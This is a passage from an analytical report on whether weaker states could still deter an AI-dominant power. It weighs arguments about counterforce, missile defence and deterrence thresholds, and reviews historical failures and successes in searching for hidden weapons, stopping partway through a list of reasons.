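# Residual retaliation by weaker states against an AI-dominant power

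## What residual retaliation is and why an AI lead puts it in question

Residual retaliation is the punishment a weaker state can still inflict after a stronger one has neutralized most of its forces. The question has become pressing because one country might one day pull so far ahead in artificial intelligence that it could find, disable or shoot down its rivals' nuclear weapons. Those weapons currently limit what even a far richer state can do to another nuclear power. Without them, the weaker side would have to give in or rely on whatever other ways it still had of hurting the attacker.

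### Deterrence, second strike and counterforce

A state deters an adversary by persuading it not to act. Sometimes it does this by being able to block an attack, so that the adversary expects to fail. But no state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so nuclear states mostly deter by threatening to retaliate, which strategists call deterrence by punishment.

The threat depends on the second strike, meaning retaliation with nuclear forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, said in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that striking first would be suicidal so long as both sides can do unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. States protect their second strike in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers.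 Russia and China also mount missiles on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

A counterforce attack tries to destroy an enemy's weapons before it can use them. An attack that destroyed every weapon, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", would leave the victim unable to retaliate.

The United States came closer to being able to carry out a splendid first strike in the early 1980s than most people remember. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a secret 1983 government study which found that, on generous assumptions, the new and very accurate MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy was also good at following Soviet missile submarines, though how good is disputed. The submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to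 reach the open ocean. Pimpale writes that the Americans could track almost all of them. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who gave the interview with Lalwani, says the American advantage was never large enough to make a splendid first strike possible. Tracking almost all of the submarines would not be enough for an attacker, because by Winter-Levy's figure a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

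### What counts as AI dominance

In this report, an AI-dominant power is a state whose lead in AI gives it far better surveillance, weapons, defences and industry than any rival. Its rivals' nuclear weapons may or may not still deter it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals in most respects but nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", in which nuclear deterrence fails too.

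Dominance below the nuclear level would already change a great deal. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear threats protect only a state's most vital interests. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), it would lose the power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. North Korea shows how much that ability is worth. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight but still cannot make it yield on matters it cares about.

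Residual retaliation becomes a weaker state's main defence only under a strategic monopoly, which is much harder to achieve than an AI lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for such a monopoly. The gain in military capability has to come as a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual one with their own AI projects, and it has to destroy nuclear powers' ability to threaten retaliation. Rivals who saw the leap coming could also interfere. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to, and describe a regime of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in which states sabotage any rival's bid for unilateral AI dominance before it succeeds. The case considered here is therefore a weaker state that either did not see the lead coming or failed to stop it.

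### Three routes to defeating a nuclear force

Lalwani divides the possible attacks on a second strike into three types: destroying the weapons, blocking the order to launch them, and shooting them down after launch.

Destroying the weapons means finding them, and submarines are the hardest to find. They move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and background noise drowns out the little sound they make. In Winter-Levy's account of the strongest case for AI, machine learning would combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that no human analyst could piece together. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface in some conditions, laser satellites that could see down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow whatever the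 satellites detect. Missiles on trucks seem easier for AI to find, since the United States probably already collects more data on them than its analysts can read. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep those trucks in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attacker would have only a handful of submarines to search for.

The networks that carry launch orders are a more uncertain target. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American network, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground, where better targeting makes little difference. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way to disrupt these networks, but also the hardest for outsiders to assess. Even delaying launch orders might be enough if it gave the attacker time to destroy the remaining launchers. Pimpale calculates that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten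 minutes, while leaders would need fifteen or more to assess a warning and order a reply. Some states have prepared for this. British submarines, for example, carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed.

Present capabilities fall furthest short in interception. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit, according to Pimpale. If each were fired at a different warhead, they would stop about 24, and Russia or China could send hundreds of warheads, along with decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a figure of $3.5 trillion over twenty years as the possible cost of a system that might handle North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Pimpale's alternative is thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and around 100,000 in orbit. The orbital interceptors would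 revive Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the United States dropped because of its cost.

None of the three has to work perfectly if they are used together. A cyberattack gives the attacker more time for the search, the strike destroys most of the force, and the interceptors stop the rest. For this reason, Pimpale regards missile defence as the part that makes the scheme viable.

### Would nuclear deterrence hold?

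Lalwani and Winter-Levy think weaker states would probably still be able to retaliate against a power with an AI lead. They accept that AI will improve each part of the attack, but they expect the other side to respond, and many of the responses are cheap. Decoys, camouflage and faster launchers do not require AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker also needs to be nearly certain that its strike will work, and it can't be, because nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine at once or test malware on a rival's real nuclear network without risking war. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system knew where all of China's nuclear weapons were would believe it and stake his country on it. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), they argue that even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave Russia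 or China able to inflict vast damage on the United States.

Other writers rate the hider's chances even higher. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites RAND scholar Edward Geist, who argues that AI may improve deception and so act as a "fog of war machine". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* concludes that decisive leads in the contest between hiders and finders may be brief and hard to recognize while they last.

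The opposing case is mainly about money. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the newsletter AI Frontiers, argues that deterrence has survived because defeating it costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralize each extra dollar of the other's weapons. In his illustration, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, a tenth of the missile's price. He thinks this could make counterforce realistic by the mid-2030s. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads could also cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which he fears would make leaders more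 willing to attempt a counterforce strike.

AI could plausibly make interceptors cheaper, but it is doubtful that their cost would fall this far. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold, whereas the article forecasts a tenfold fall (though Pimpale's longer essay speaks of "orders of magnitude"). On the same figures, a tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, before the other side added any decoys. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale's evidence comes from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on producing what they sell. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become some 70 to 80% cheaper. Pimpale's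 answer is that much of the price of components is really the cost of engineering. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. It is unclear whether this holds across a whole weapons programme.

His example also holds the weaker state's costs fixed. A country that lags in AI still has some AI, and Pimpale himself expects Russia to use open models several years behind the frontier. The weaker state's costs would therefore fall too, but later. Deterrence then depends on how long the gap lasts compared with how long the leader needs to build.

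Winter-Levy starts from the opposing side but reaches nearly the same conclusion. He says the critical question is how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how quickly threatened states adapt. He accepts that a very fast takeoff, with AI going from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, could create periods of danger. Some of the danger would also be invisible. Rivals can see a country launch large numbers of satellites, but they may never learn that it has become much better at interpreting the data it already had. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a position in between. It argues that counterforce is unlikely to succeed alone but might in combination with missile defence, and concludes that nuclear deterrents mainly buy time.

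Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the stronger argument for the near term, since the attacker has to succeed at everything and the defender needs only one part of the attack to fail. They acknowledge that they become less confident as the assumed lead grows. Nobody can settle the question empirically yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, acknowledges the same limit for the whole field, because militaries have barely begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems.

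### How far away such a lead is

Today's AI leads are far smaller than these scenarios require. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and thinks it could easily reverse, because China's larger industrial capacity matters more the longer the race goes on. He also estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build a usable first-strike capability. With a seven-month gap, the follower would have equally good AI long before the leader finished building. The necessary hardware also barely exists. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation in 2028, and its space-based missile defence, Golden Dome, is at an early stage.

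Two things could make this less reassuring. AI that helps develop its own successors may widen a small lead, an effect Pimpale compares to a flywheel. Governments may also misjudge where they stand. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, but the Modern War Institute article says there will probably be no equivalent way to detect the arrival of superintelligence. However, the article also cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, whose work on electricity and other general technologies suggests that states take years or decades to absorb them.

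### What a weaker state could fall back on

Suppose the pessimists turn out to be right, and a dominant power can deal with nearly all of a rival's silos, submarines and mobile launchers. The rival may still be able to deter it. Every attacker has some damage threshold, an expected loss at which it prefers not to attack, and a weaker state that can credibly threaten more than that does not need a normal nuclear force. The candidates are a mixed group:

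- nuclear weapons outside the ordinary force, whether hidden at home or smuggled into the attacker's territory in advance;
- delivery systems that go around missile defences, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo with a claimed range of thousands of miles;
- biological weapons, which Pimpale files under "doomsday weapons";
- attacks on undersea cables and satellites;
- sabotage and cyberattack inside the dominant power's own territory;
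- armed and popular resistance to an occupation, of the kind that wore down the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its complete technological superiority.

Some of these measures could appear well before any country has the lead that would make them necessary. Pimpale expects major powers to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning if they merely believe their deterrents are weakening. Goldstein and Salib think a frightened state might go further and give more people the authority to launch, or rig its weapons to fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. It might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, reasoning that enough explosions would wreck the climate for everyone and that no missile defence could prevent this. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because each one raises the chance of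 a nuclear launch that no government intended.

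## How much surviving damage is enough to deter

For a single hidden weapon, four factors determine whether the expected loss reaches the dominant power's damage threshold. The threat deters when:

*chance it survives the search × chance the order is given × chance it arrives × damage done > gain from attacking*

All of these factors are the dominant power's own estimates. A missile that would fail on the launch pad can therefore deter very well if the attacker doesn't know that, while even a working weapon deters nobody if the attacker believes it has already found the weapon. The factors multiply, so a bad enough weakness in one, such as having nobody left to order the use of a perfectly hidden bomb, cancels the others.

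The test assumes leaders average over possible outcomes, which real leaders don't always do. Some would refuse a 1% chance of losing a city whatever the prize, and others would gamble. The test is still a good way to find the weakest part of a threat.

### A worked example

Suppose a weaker state has hidden 20 nuclear weapons. The dominant power thinks each one has a 5% chance of escaping its search and, if it escapes, a 20% chance of getting through its defences. Assume for now that the weaker state is certain to order retaliation. Each weapon then has a 1% chance of arriving (0.05 × 0.20). If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one arrives. With 100 weapons, that chance rises to 63%.

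These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each weapon's chance of getting through is independent of the others'. A single breakthrough might defeat all the hidden weapons at once (a common-mode failure). The attacker might build a sensor that detects every one of them, or recruit an official who knows all the sites. AI that suddenly gets better at interpreting existing data, Winter-Levy's example in the 80,000 Hours interview, would have the same effect. If such a breakthrough has a 30% chance of happening, the calculation above applies only in the other 70% of cases. The chance that at least one weapon arrives then falls from 18% to about 13% for the smaller force, and from 63% to about 44% for the larger one.

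Building more weapons can't raise the chance of retaliation above 70%. Adding a second kind of weapon that the same breakthrough would not expose raises that limit. The table gives the chance that at least one weapon arrives in each case.

| Hidden weapons | No common-mode failure | One kind of weapon, 30% chance of common-mode failure | Two kinds in equal numbers, each with a separate 30% chance |
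| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 48% |
| 500 | 99% | 70% | 87% |

Having two kinds of weapons hardly helps the smallest force, since most of its weapons would fail individually anyway. It helps the largest force a lot, provided the two kinds fail independently. They might not, since an informer on the planning staff could know about both.

Extra weapons still increase the expected damage. Even with the 30% chance of common-mode failure, the average number of weapons arriving rises from 0.14 with a force of 20 to 0.7 with 100 and 3.5 with 500. A cautious attacker would take that increase seriously, but a reckless one might consider only that it had at least a 30% chance of escaping retaliation, however many weapons the weaker state built.

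The 30% is also an outsider's estimate, and the dominant power would know much more about whether it had made the breakthrough. If it had, its own estimate of the chance of retaliation would drop towards zero, and the weaker state might not notice that anything had changed. The weaker state would then be protected only by the dominant power's doubt about whether the breakthrough was as good as it looked.

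Deterrence is weaker if the order to retaliate might never arrive. A successful decapitation, meaning an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could give that order, can keep every weapon from being used, so it is another common-mode failure. If the attacker puts the chance of the order arriving at one half, the 13% and 44% fall to about 6% and 22%.

### The case that a little is enough

A long tradition of strategic thought holds that even a 13% chance of losing a city would stop a determined attacker. French strategists of the 1960s, among them General Pierre Gallois, built a doctrine on the idea that weak states could deter strong ones. France could not match the Soviet arsenal, but they argued that it only had to threaten more damage than conquering France was worth. By this reasoning, a smaller country can manage with a smaller deterrent, because an attacker has less to gain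 by conquering it.

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary at the time, held that American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans (quoted in Wu 2013, *Certainty of Uncertainty*).

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought that strategists had lost sight of how bad even one nuclear explosion would be. In 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*, he described the destruction of a single city as unthinkably horrifying and called analysts who set levels of acceptable loss "inhuman". He later gave the name "existential deterrence" to the caution that nuclear weapons produce by existing, whatever each side's plans for them. In 1983 he wrote that an attacker would have to destroy very nearly 100% of its opponent's weapons to be safe. But Bundy was writing about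 the United States and the Soviet Union, and he assumed that both would keep weapons able to survive an attack. An AI-dominant power might be able to deprive a weaker state of such weapons.

The political scientist Avery Goldstein applied similar reasoning to weaker nuclear states. He argued that China could deter an attack without being sure it could retaliate, as long as the attacker could not be sure of preventing retaliation. This is known as first-strike uncertainty. Wu, who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, accepts the logic but finds Goldstein too optimistic, because the uncertainty can be too small to deter an attack. Wu uses the history of China's arsenal to look for how much uncertainty is enough.

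In 1969 China's nuclear force was too small to deter the Soviet Union. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on the border, and the Soviet leadership seriously considered a nuclear strike. China had two slow nuclear-capable bombers that were easy to shoot down, and a few medium-range missiles that depended on fixed facilities. A former Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Moscow did not fear China's nuclear potential at the time. Wu concludes that the prospect of a "people's war" deterred the Soviet Union instead. A Soviet marshal reportedly said in 1970 that a limited strike would lead to endless guerrilla warfare and a large one would lead to world war.

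By 1974, American intelligence credited China with a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union, based on about 25 DF-3 missiles. The DF-3 was a poor weapon by superpower standards. It used liquid fuel, travelled with a convoy of service trucks and took at least four hours to prepare for launch. But China could move and hide these missiles, and Wu argues that this was enough to convince both superpowers that they could not destroy all of them.

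Wu dates Chinese leaders' confidence in their ability to retaliate to the mid-1980s, about ten years after their adversaries had begun to believe in it. China's missile troops could not launch without technical help from the defence industry or the test bases until March 1977, when they did so for the first time in an exercise. Foreign intelligence agencies could see that China had deployed missiles but not whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the crews could.

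This is good evidence that a small, unreliable force can look dangerous to a stronger enemy, but weaker evidence about what would stop an attack. Wu infers the threshold from what intelligence agencies believed, not from a crisis in which a state that wanted to strike held back for fear of 25 missiles. For the Soviet side, he has no internal estimates, only a later article by a Russian colonel. The gap in perceptions also depended on the limits of 1970s intelligence. An AI-dominant power might well discover that the crews could not launch, and then the bluff would fail.

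Wu's later paper, *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in any of them. China apparently thought this was good enough. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, were also struck by how much vulnerability China accepted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), Chinese strategists believe that nuclear weapons deter by their nature and that the specific number is not important.

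That confidence was conditional. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) reports that most Chinese authors see no need for parity with the United States as long as both countries remain vulnerable to each other. If the stronger side undermines the weaker side's second strike, the weaker side has to build more weapons. China went from roughly two dozen intercontinental missiles at the end of the Cold War to about eight dozen by 2021, when outside observers identified hundreds of new silos under construction. Wieninger's *China's Nuclear Rise* (2025) says the growth up to 2021 probably reflected a fear that American missile defences could cancel China's ability to retaliate. Sankaran's *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (2025) notes that American officials have long insisted those defences are meant only for "rogue states".

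### The case that it takes much more

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, set the most demanding standard. He wanted "assured destruction", by which he meant that American forces could absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Even the force of 500 weapons in the worked example would fall far short of this standard, because only three or four would be expected to arrive.

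But McNamara's figures are weak evidence of what would have frightened Soviet leaders. They were based largely on the point at which extra warheads stopped adding much damage, which for the Soviet Union was around 400 one-megaton weapons. American planners also wanted forces adequate under the worst assumptions. Wu observes that the United States bought more weapons to overcome uncertainty, while China relied on uncertainty to help it deter and bought fewer. Following Healey's rule, the high standard may also have reflected the United States' need to reassure allies as well as deter an enemy.

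A more serious objection is that a small arsenal may never reach its targets. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote in the 1950s that attacking the United States would be folly even if it had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers against ten thousand Soviet warheads. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, replied that this assumed the ten bombs would arrive, and that even if they did, shelters might keep the losses tolerable. When *Air Force* magazine reprinted Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), its editor wrote that deterrence depends on what a state would have left after an attack, not on what it has before it.

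Academics and American policymakers also disagree about whether reducing the damage is worthwhile when some will get through, as Winter-Levy explains in the 80,000 Hours interview. Most academics hold that destroying even 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little. American policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Glaser and Fetter (2016) define damage limitation as the ability to meaningfully reduce the damage China could inflict in an all-out retaliatory attack. They note that the US government's 2010 review of nuclear policy did not settle whether to preserve that ability or accept growing vulnerability.

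The damage-limitation view matters here because an AI-dominant power might reduce the expected loss by far more than any state has managed before. In the worked example, the chance that at least one of the 20 weapons arrives would be about 64% without missile defences. Defences that stop four out of five weapons cut it to 18%, before allowing for common-mode failure. That reduction might lead an attacker to consider a strike it would otherwise have ruled out.

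Defences would also change how the dominant power behaves before any war. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, analyses crises between the United States and a small nuclear-armed adversary. He concludes that missile defence would give the United States somewhat more freedom of action and make the adversary more likely to back down. But it could also raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because an American government that felt protected would press its interests harder.

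Missile defences can make a state less safe, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that if a stronger state presses a demand, there is a 10% chance that the adversary launches its only missile. The missile would do damage worth 100, and winning the dispute is worth 5. Without defences, the expected loss is 10, so the stronger state drops the demand and faces no risk from this dispute. With defences that stop 80% of missiles, the expected loss falls to 2, so it presses the demand, and the chance that a missile hits it rises from zero to 2%. The decision is rational on these figures, but it could be disastrous if the defences worked less well than the government believed.

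The arguments for a low threshold seem right about how much damage is enough. Few governments would knowingly lose a major city for most of the things that states fight over. The arguments are weaker on how likely retaliation must be. Healey and Bundy wrote about attackers who faced large surviving forces. Wu's threshold comes from a period without effective missile defences, and he acknowledges that nobody knows what the threshold is once the other side has them. A chance of retaliation that was enough in 1974 might have depended on surveillance failures that a dominant power would no longer have.

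### What moves the threshold

Winter-Levy says nobody can define "unacceptable damage" in advance, because it depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology. We can still identify what would raise or lower the threshold.

How much damage is enough to deter depends most on the stakes. An AI-dominant power with a fast-growing economy might see little value in a rival's land or factories, in which case even a small risk would deter it. It would value conquest much more if it feared what the rival might become. Some Soviet leaders feared China in this way in 1969. According to a Soviet defector, Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use nuclear weapons to get rid of the Chinese threat "once and for all". A weaker state that starts to hide weapons may therefore give its enemy a reason to attack before the weaker state has enough of them to deter an attack. Wu similarly thinks new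 nuclear states are in most danger before they have mobile missiles and ways to conceal them.

How much damage is enough to deter depends partly on how much the dominant power's government cares about its civilians. An elected government would be unlikely to survive taking a risk that lost a city, while leaders who answer to nobody and have deep shelters might accept the loss more easily. American planners worried about this during the Cold War, and by 1980 official policy was to threaten the Soviet leadership's shelters and military forces as well as Soviet industry. AI could make the problem worse, because governments have always needed people to work and fight for them, and a state that had automated most of its factories and armed forces would have one less reason to protect its population. It might still care for other reasons, but a rival could not rely on that.

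How much damage is enough to deter also depends on how quickly the dominant power could recover. If it kept copies of its AI systems in many places, it could restore them after an attack, and if machines did most of its industrial work, they might rebuild much of what it had lost. That would make it harder to punish. But the chip factories and power stations that the systems need are large, fixed targets and would take far longer to replace than the software. The dominant power might therefore lose its lead after a few explosions in the right places. This would be especially serious if a third country had stayed out of the war and was close behind.

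### Deterring conquest and deterring lesser demands

An arsenal that is enough to prevent a conquest can be useless against a demand for trade concessions, mainly because the weaker state is less likely to order retaliation in that case. A government facing destruction has little left to lose by retaliating, but one facing a trade demand would hardly provoke its own annihilation over access to its markets.

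The 20 weapons have a 13% chance that at least one arrives, and the damage is again valued at 100. If the dominant power thinks there is an 80% chance that the weaker state would retaliate against an invasion, its expected loss is about 10, enough to deter an invasion worth 5. If it puts the chance of retaliation over a trade concession at 1%, its expected loss is only about 0.13, so it would gain by demanding a concession worth even 1. The weaker state would need about eight times as much expected damage to deter that demand. More weapons of the same kind could not raise the chance of a hit enough, because common-mode failure caps it at 70%.

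In such disputes, a weaker state can also raise the risk of a war that neither side wants. Russia, for example, can always make nuclear escalation or an accident more likely. In Winter-Levy's account, nuclear weapons turn such disputes into contests of resolve, in which the side that cares more about the outcome has the advantage.

A residual force is harder to use against limited demands than a large arsenal. Russia can put forces on alert, move them around and still have thousands of warheads in reserve. A state with 20 hidden weapons risks revealing them if it moves them, and once it has used them, it has nothing left to prevent a conquest. It would probably keep them for a threat to its survival, which would let a dominant power make smaller demands one at a time.

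## Whether hidden weapons would stay hidden

In the worked example, each of the weaker state's weapons had a 5% chance of escaping the dominant power's search. Past searches are the best evidence on whether that figure is reasonable, and their results are mixed. In 1991 the United States and its allies controlled the sky over Iraq and still could not find missile launchers the size of a bus. Twenty years earlier, American submarines followed Soviet ones in the Atlantic, sometimes for a whole patrol.

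To escape retaliation altogether, an attacker has to know that the weapons exist, locate them, and destroy them all at once. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the next. The United States knew that Iraq had mobile missiles, for example, but that did not help its pilots find them.

### Searches that failed

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba, but American analysts never confirmed that any nuclear warheads had reached the island. The Soviet Union had shipped more than 150, about 100 of them for short-range weapons meant to repel an invasion. The CIA thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were some 40,000. Robert McNamara learned of the short-range warheads only in 1992, from a Soviet general at a conference in Havana. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended an invasion during the crisis, and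 the troops would have landed within range of nuclear weapons that nobody in Washington had confirmed were there.

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. They flew 2,493 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against Scud targets of all kinds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. About 1,500 targeted the launchers, a figure that *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) quotes from the nuclear analyst James Acton, and nobody confirmed the destruction of a single mobile one. Pilots reported hitting about 100, but analysts for the official Gulf War Air Power Survey later concluded that most of these, and possibly all, had been decoys or other objects that looked like Scuds, according to *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* from GulfLINK, a US Defense Department archive on the war. The survey's summary,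 which PBS reproduces, reports that aircrews on patrol saw a Scud launch 42 times but could make out the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases.

GulfLINK (1996) nevertheless credits the hunt with reducing Iraq's launches from about five missiles a day in the first ten days of the war to about one a day in the remaining 33. That reduction is useful in a conventional war, but it would not be enough if the missiles were nuclear, because Iraq still fired more than 30 in those 33 days.

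From 1991 to 1995, United Nations inspectors searched for Iraq's biological weapons with a legal right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme, as the Soviet Union had long denied a far larger one. The inspectors visited the main production plant in 1991, but Iraq said it was an animal-feed factory and they could not prove otherwise. They eventually built their case on trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected the next month. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

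In Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces put out dummy tanks, guns and bridges for NATO's aircraft to bomb. In September, NATO said it had hit 93 tanks. A US Air Force team searching on the ground found only 14 wrecked tanks, according to a report that *Newsweek* obtained the following year. American commanders disputed the lower figure, partly because Serbian troops could have towed wrecks away, so decoys probably explain only some of the gap.

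In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about 1,400 people, looked for them while American troops occupied the country and many of Iraq's senior scientists were in custody. It found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in the early 1990s. The agencies were wrong partly because analysts remembered how much Iraq had concealed before 1995 and took the lack of evidence as a sign that it was concealing weapons again. Similar suspicion could help a weaker state, because an attacker might believe it has weapons it doesn't have. But it could also lead to an attack, as the mistaken belief about Iraq's weapons was part of the reason for the invasion.

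### Searches that succeeded

Long and Green think the failures have given strategists far too much confidence in hidden weapons. Their first example is from the 1950s, when American planners chose Soviet targets using a programme called Wringer, which interviewed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, many of them prisoners of war. Most analysts at RAND didn't know about this intelligence and believed that the United States could not target Soviet bomber bases because it didn't know where they were. Andrew Marshall, one of the few who did know, had concluded by 1960 that Soviet bombers were "sitting ducks", because crews needed six to eight hours just to load them. From 1960, satellites photographed the whole country.

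The US Navy searched for Soviet submarines by listening to a middle layer of the ocean where sound can travel very long distances with little loss. Sound travels faster in the warm water above this layer and under the high pressure below it, so it keeps bending back towards the middle. Microphones on the seabed could detect submarines from hundreds of miles away but gave only a rough position, so aircraft or a quiet American submarine then went to find the Soviet vessel and follow it. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the ones they were trailing. Lieber and Press (2017), in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, say that in some periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

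The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s by building submarines with much longer-range missiles. These could threaten the United States from waters close to home, where the Soviet navy could protect them and the sea was too shallow for the deep sound layer. The Americans countered with ships that towed long lines of microphones, and with temporary microphone networks that they could lay near the Soviet patrol areas. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said he had felt "very comfortable" about the Navy's ability to attack the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

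The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. The Soviet Union deployed its first truck-mounted intercontinental missile in 1985, and that July President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons. American satellites were used to intercept radio traffic between the launchers, their support vehicles and headquarters, while engineers worked on a stealthy drone to follow the launchers. The drone never entered service. An official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, spends two pages on the agency's part in this work, but censors removed both. Long and Green also cite a Russian officer's statement that radio intercepts revealed the positions of rail-mobile missiles, but the officer took this from the Western press.

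Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires Long and Green's research but predicts that the strategists they criticise will object to how often they write "likely", "could have" and "suggestive". I would put more weight on the official goal for mobile missiles, which was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of them. Even if the programme had met that goal, up to half of the launchers would have survived, each with a missile that could reach the United States.

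Lieber and Press add that greater accuracy has made weapons easier to destroy once an attacker has located them. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about a 90% chance by 2017. (Inside Science, previewing their research, gave 80%.) Concrete therefore protects a weapon much less than it used to, so a weaker state has to rely on the attacker not knowing where to aim.

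Lieber and Press argue that better sensors are also eroding the protection weapons get from being hidden. Their strongest evidence is an analysis of how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that they acknowledge the result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia or China. He adds that secrecy forced them to rely on Cold War data about submarines' vulnerability, which does not show how vulnerable submarines are today. A letter to the American Physical Society (APS) objects more broadly that Lieber and Press describe the searchers' progress without comparing it with the hiders'. For instance, improvements in electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons may make the searchers' equipment easier to attack.

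### Why neither list gives a success rate

Public cases make hiding look easier than it was, so counting the failures and successes above does not give the odds of staying hidden. Failed searches tend to become famous because somebody later reveals what the searchers missed, while successful ones tend to stay secret because a state that learns how its enemy found its weapons will fix the problem. Long and Green repeat a claim that the Americans once found a way to stop the Soviet leadership's orders from reaching its nuclear forces, and that the Soviets apparently closed the gap at some point.

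The opposite bias also exists, because some weapons may have stayed hidden so well that nobody outside the state concerned has heard of them. The Cuban warheads were nearly such a case, since their story came out only after thirty years and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Accounts of successful concealment also come largely from people who had reason to be proud of it, and no war ever tested whether it would have held.

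The famous cases also differ from the one that matters here. Long and Green give five reasons why the Scud hunt is a poor guide to a search for mobile nuclear missiles:

- The Americans had hardly studied the Scud force beforehand and did not know its launch sites or hiding places.
- Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which gave American listeners little to intercept. A nuclear force that did the same would receive its orders slowly and might lose contact altogether.
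- The coalition used slow aircraft with conventional bombs. Fast nuclear missiles can destroy a target whose position the attacker knows only roughly.
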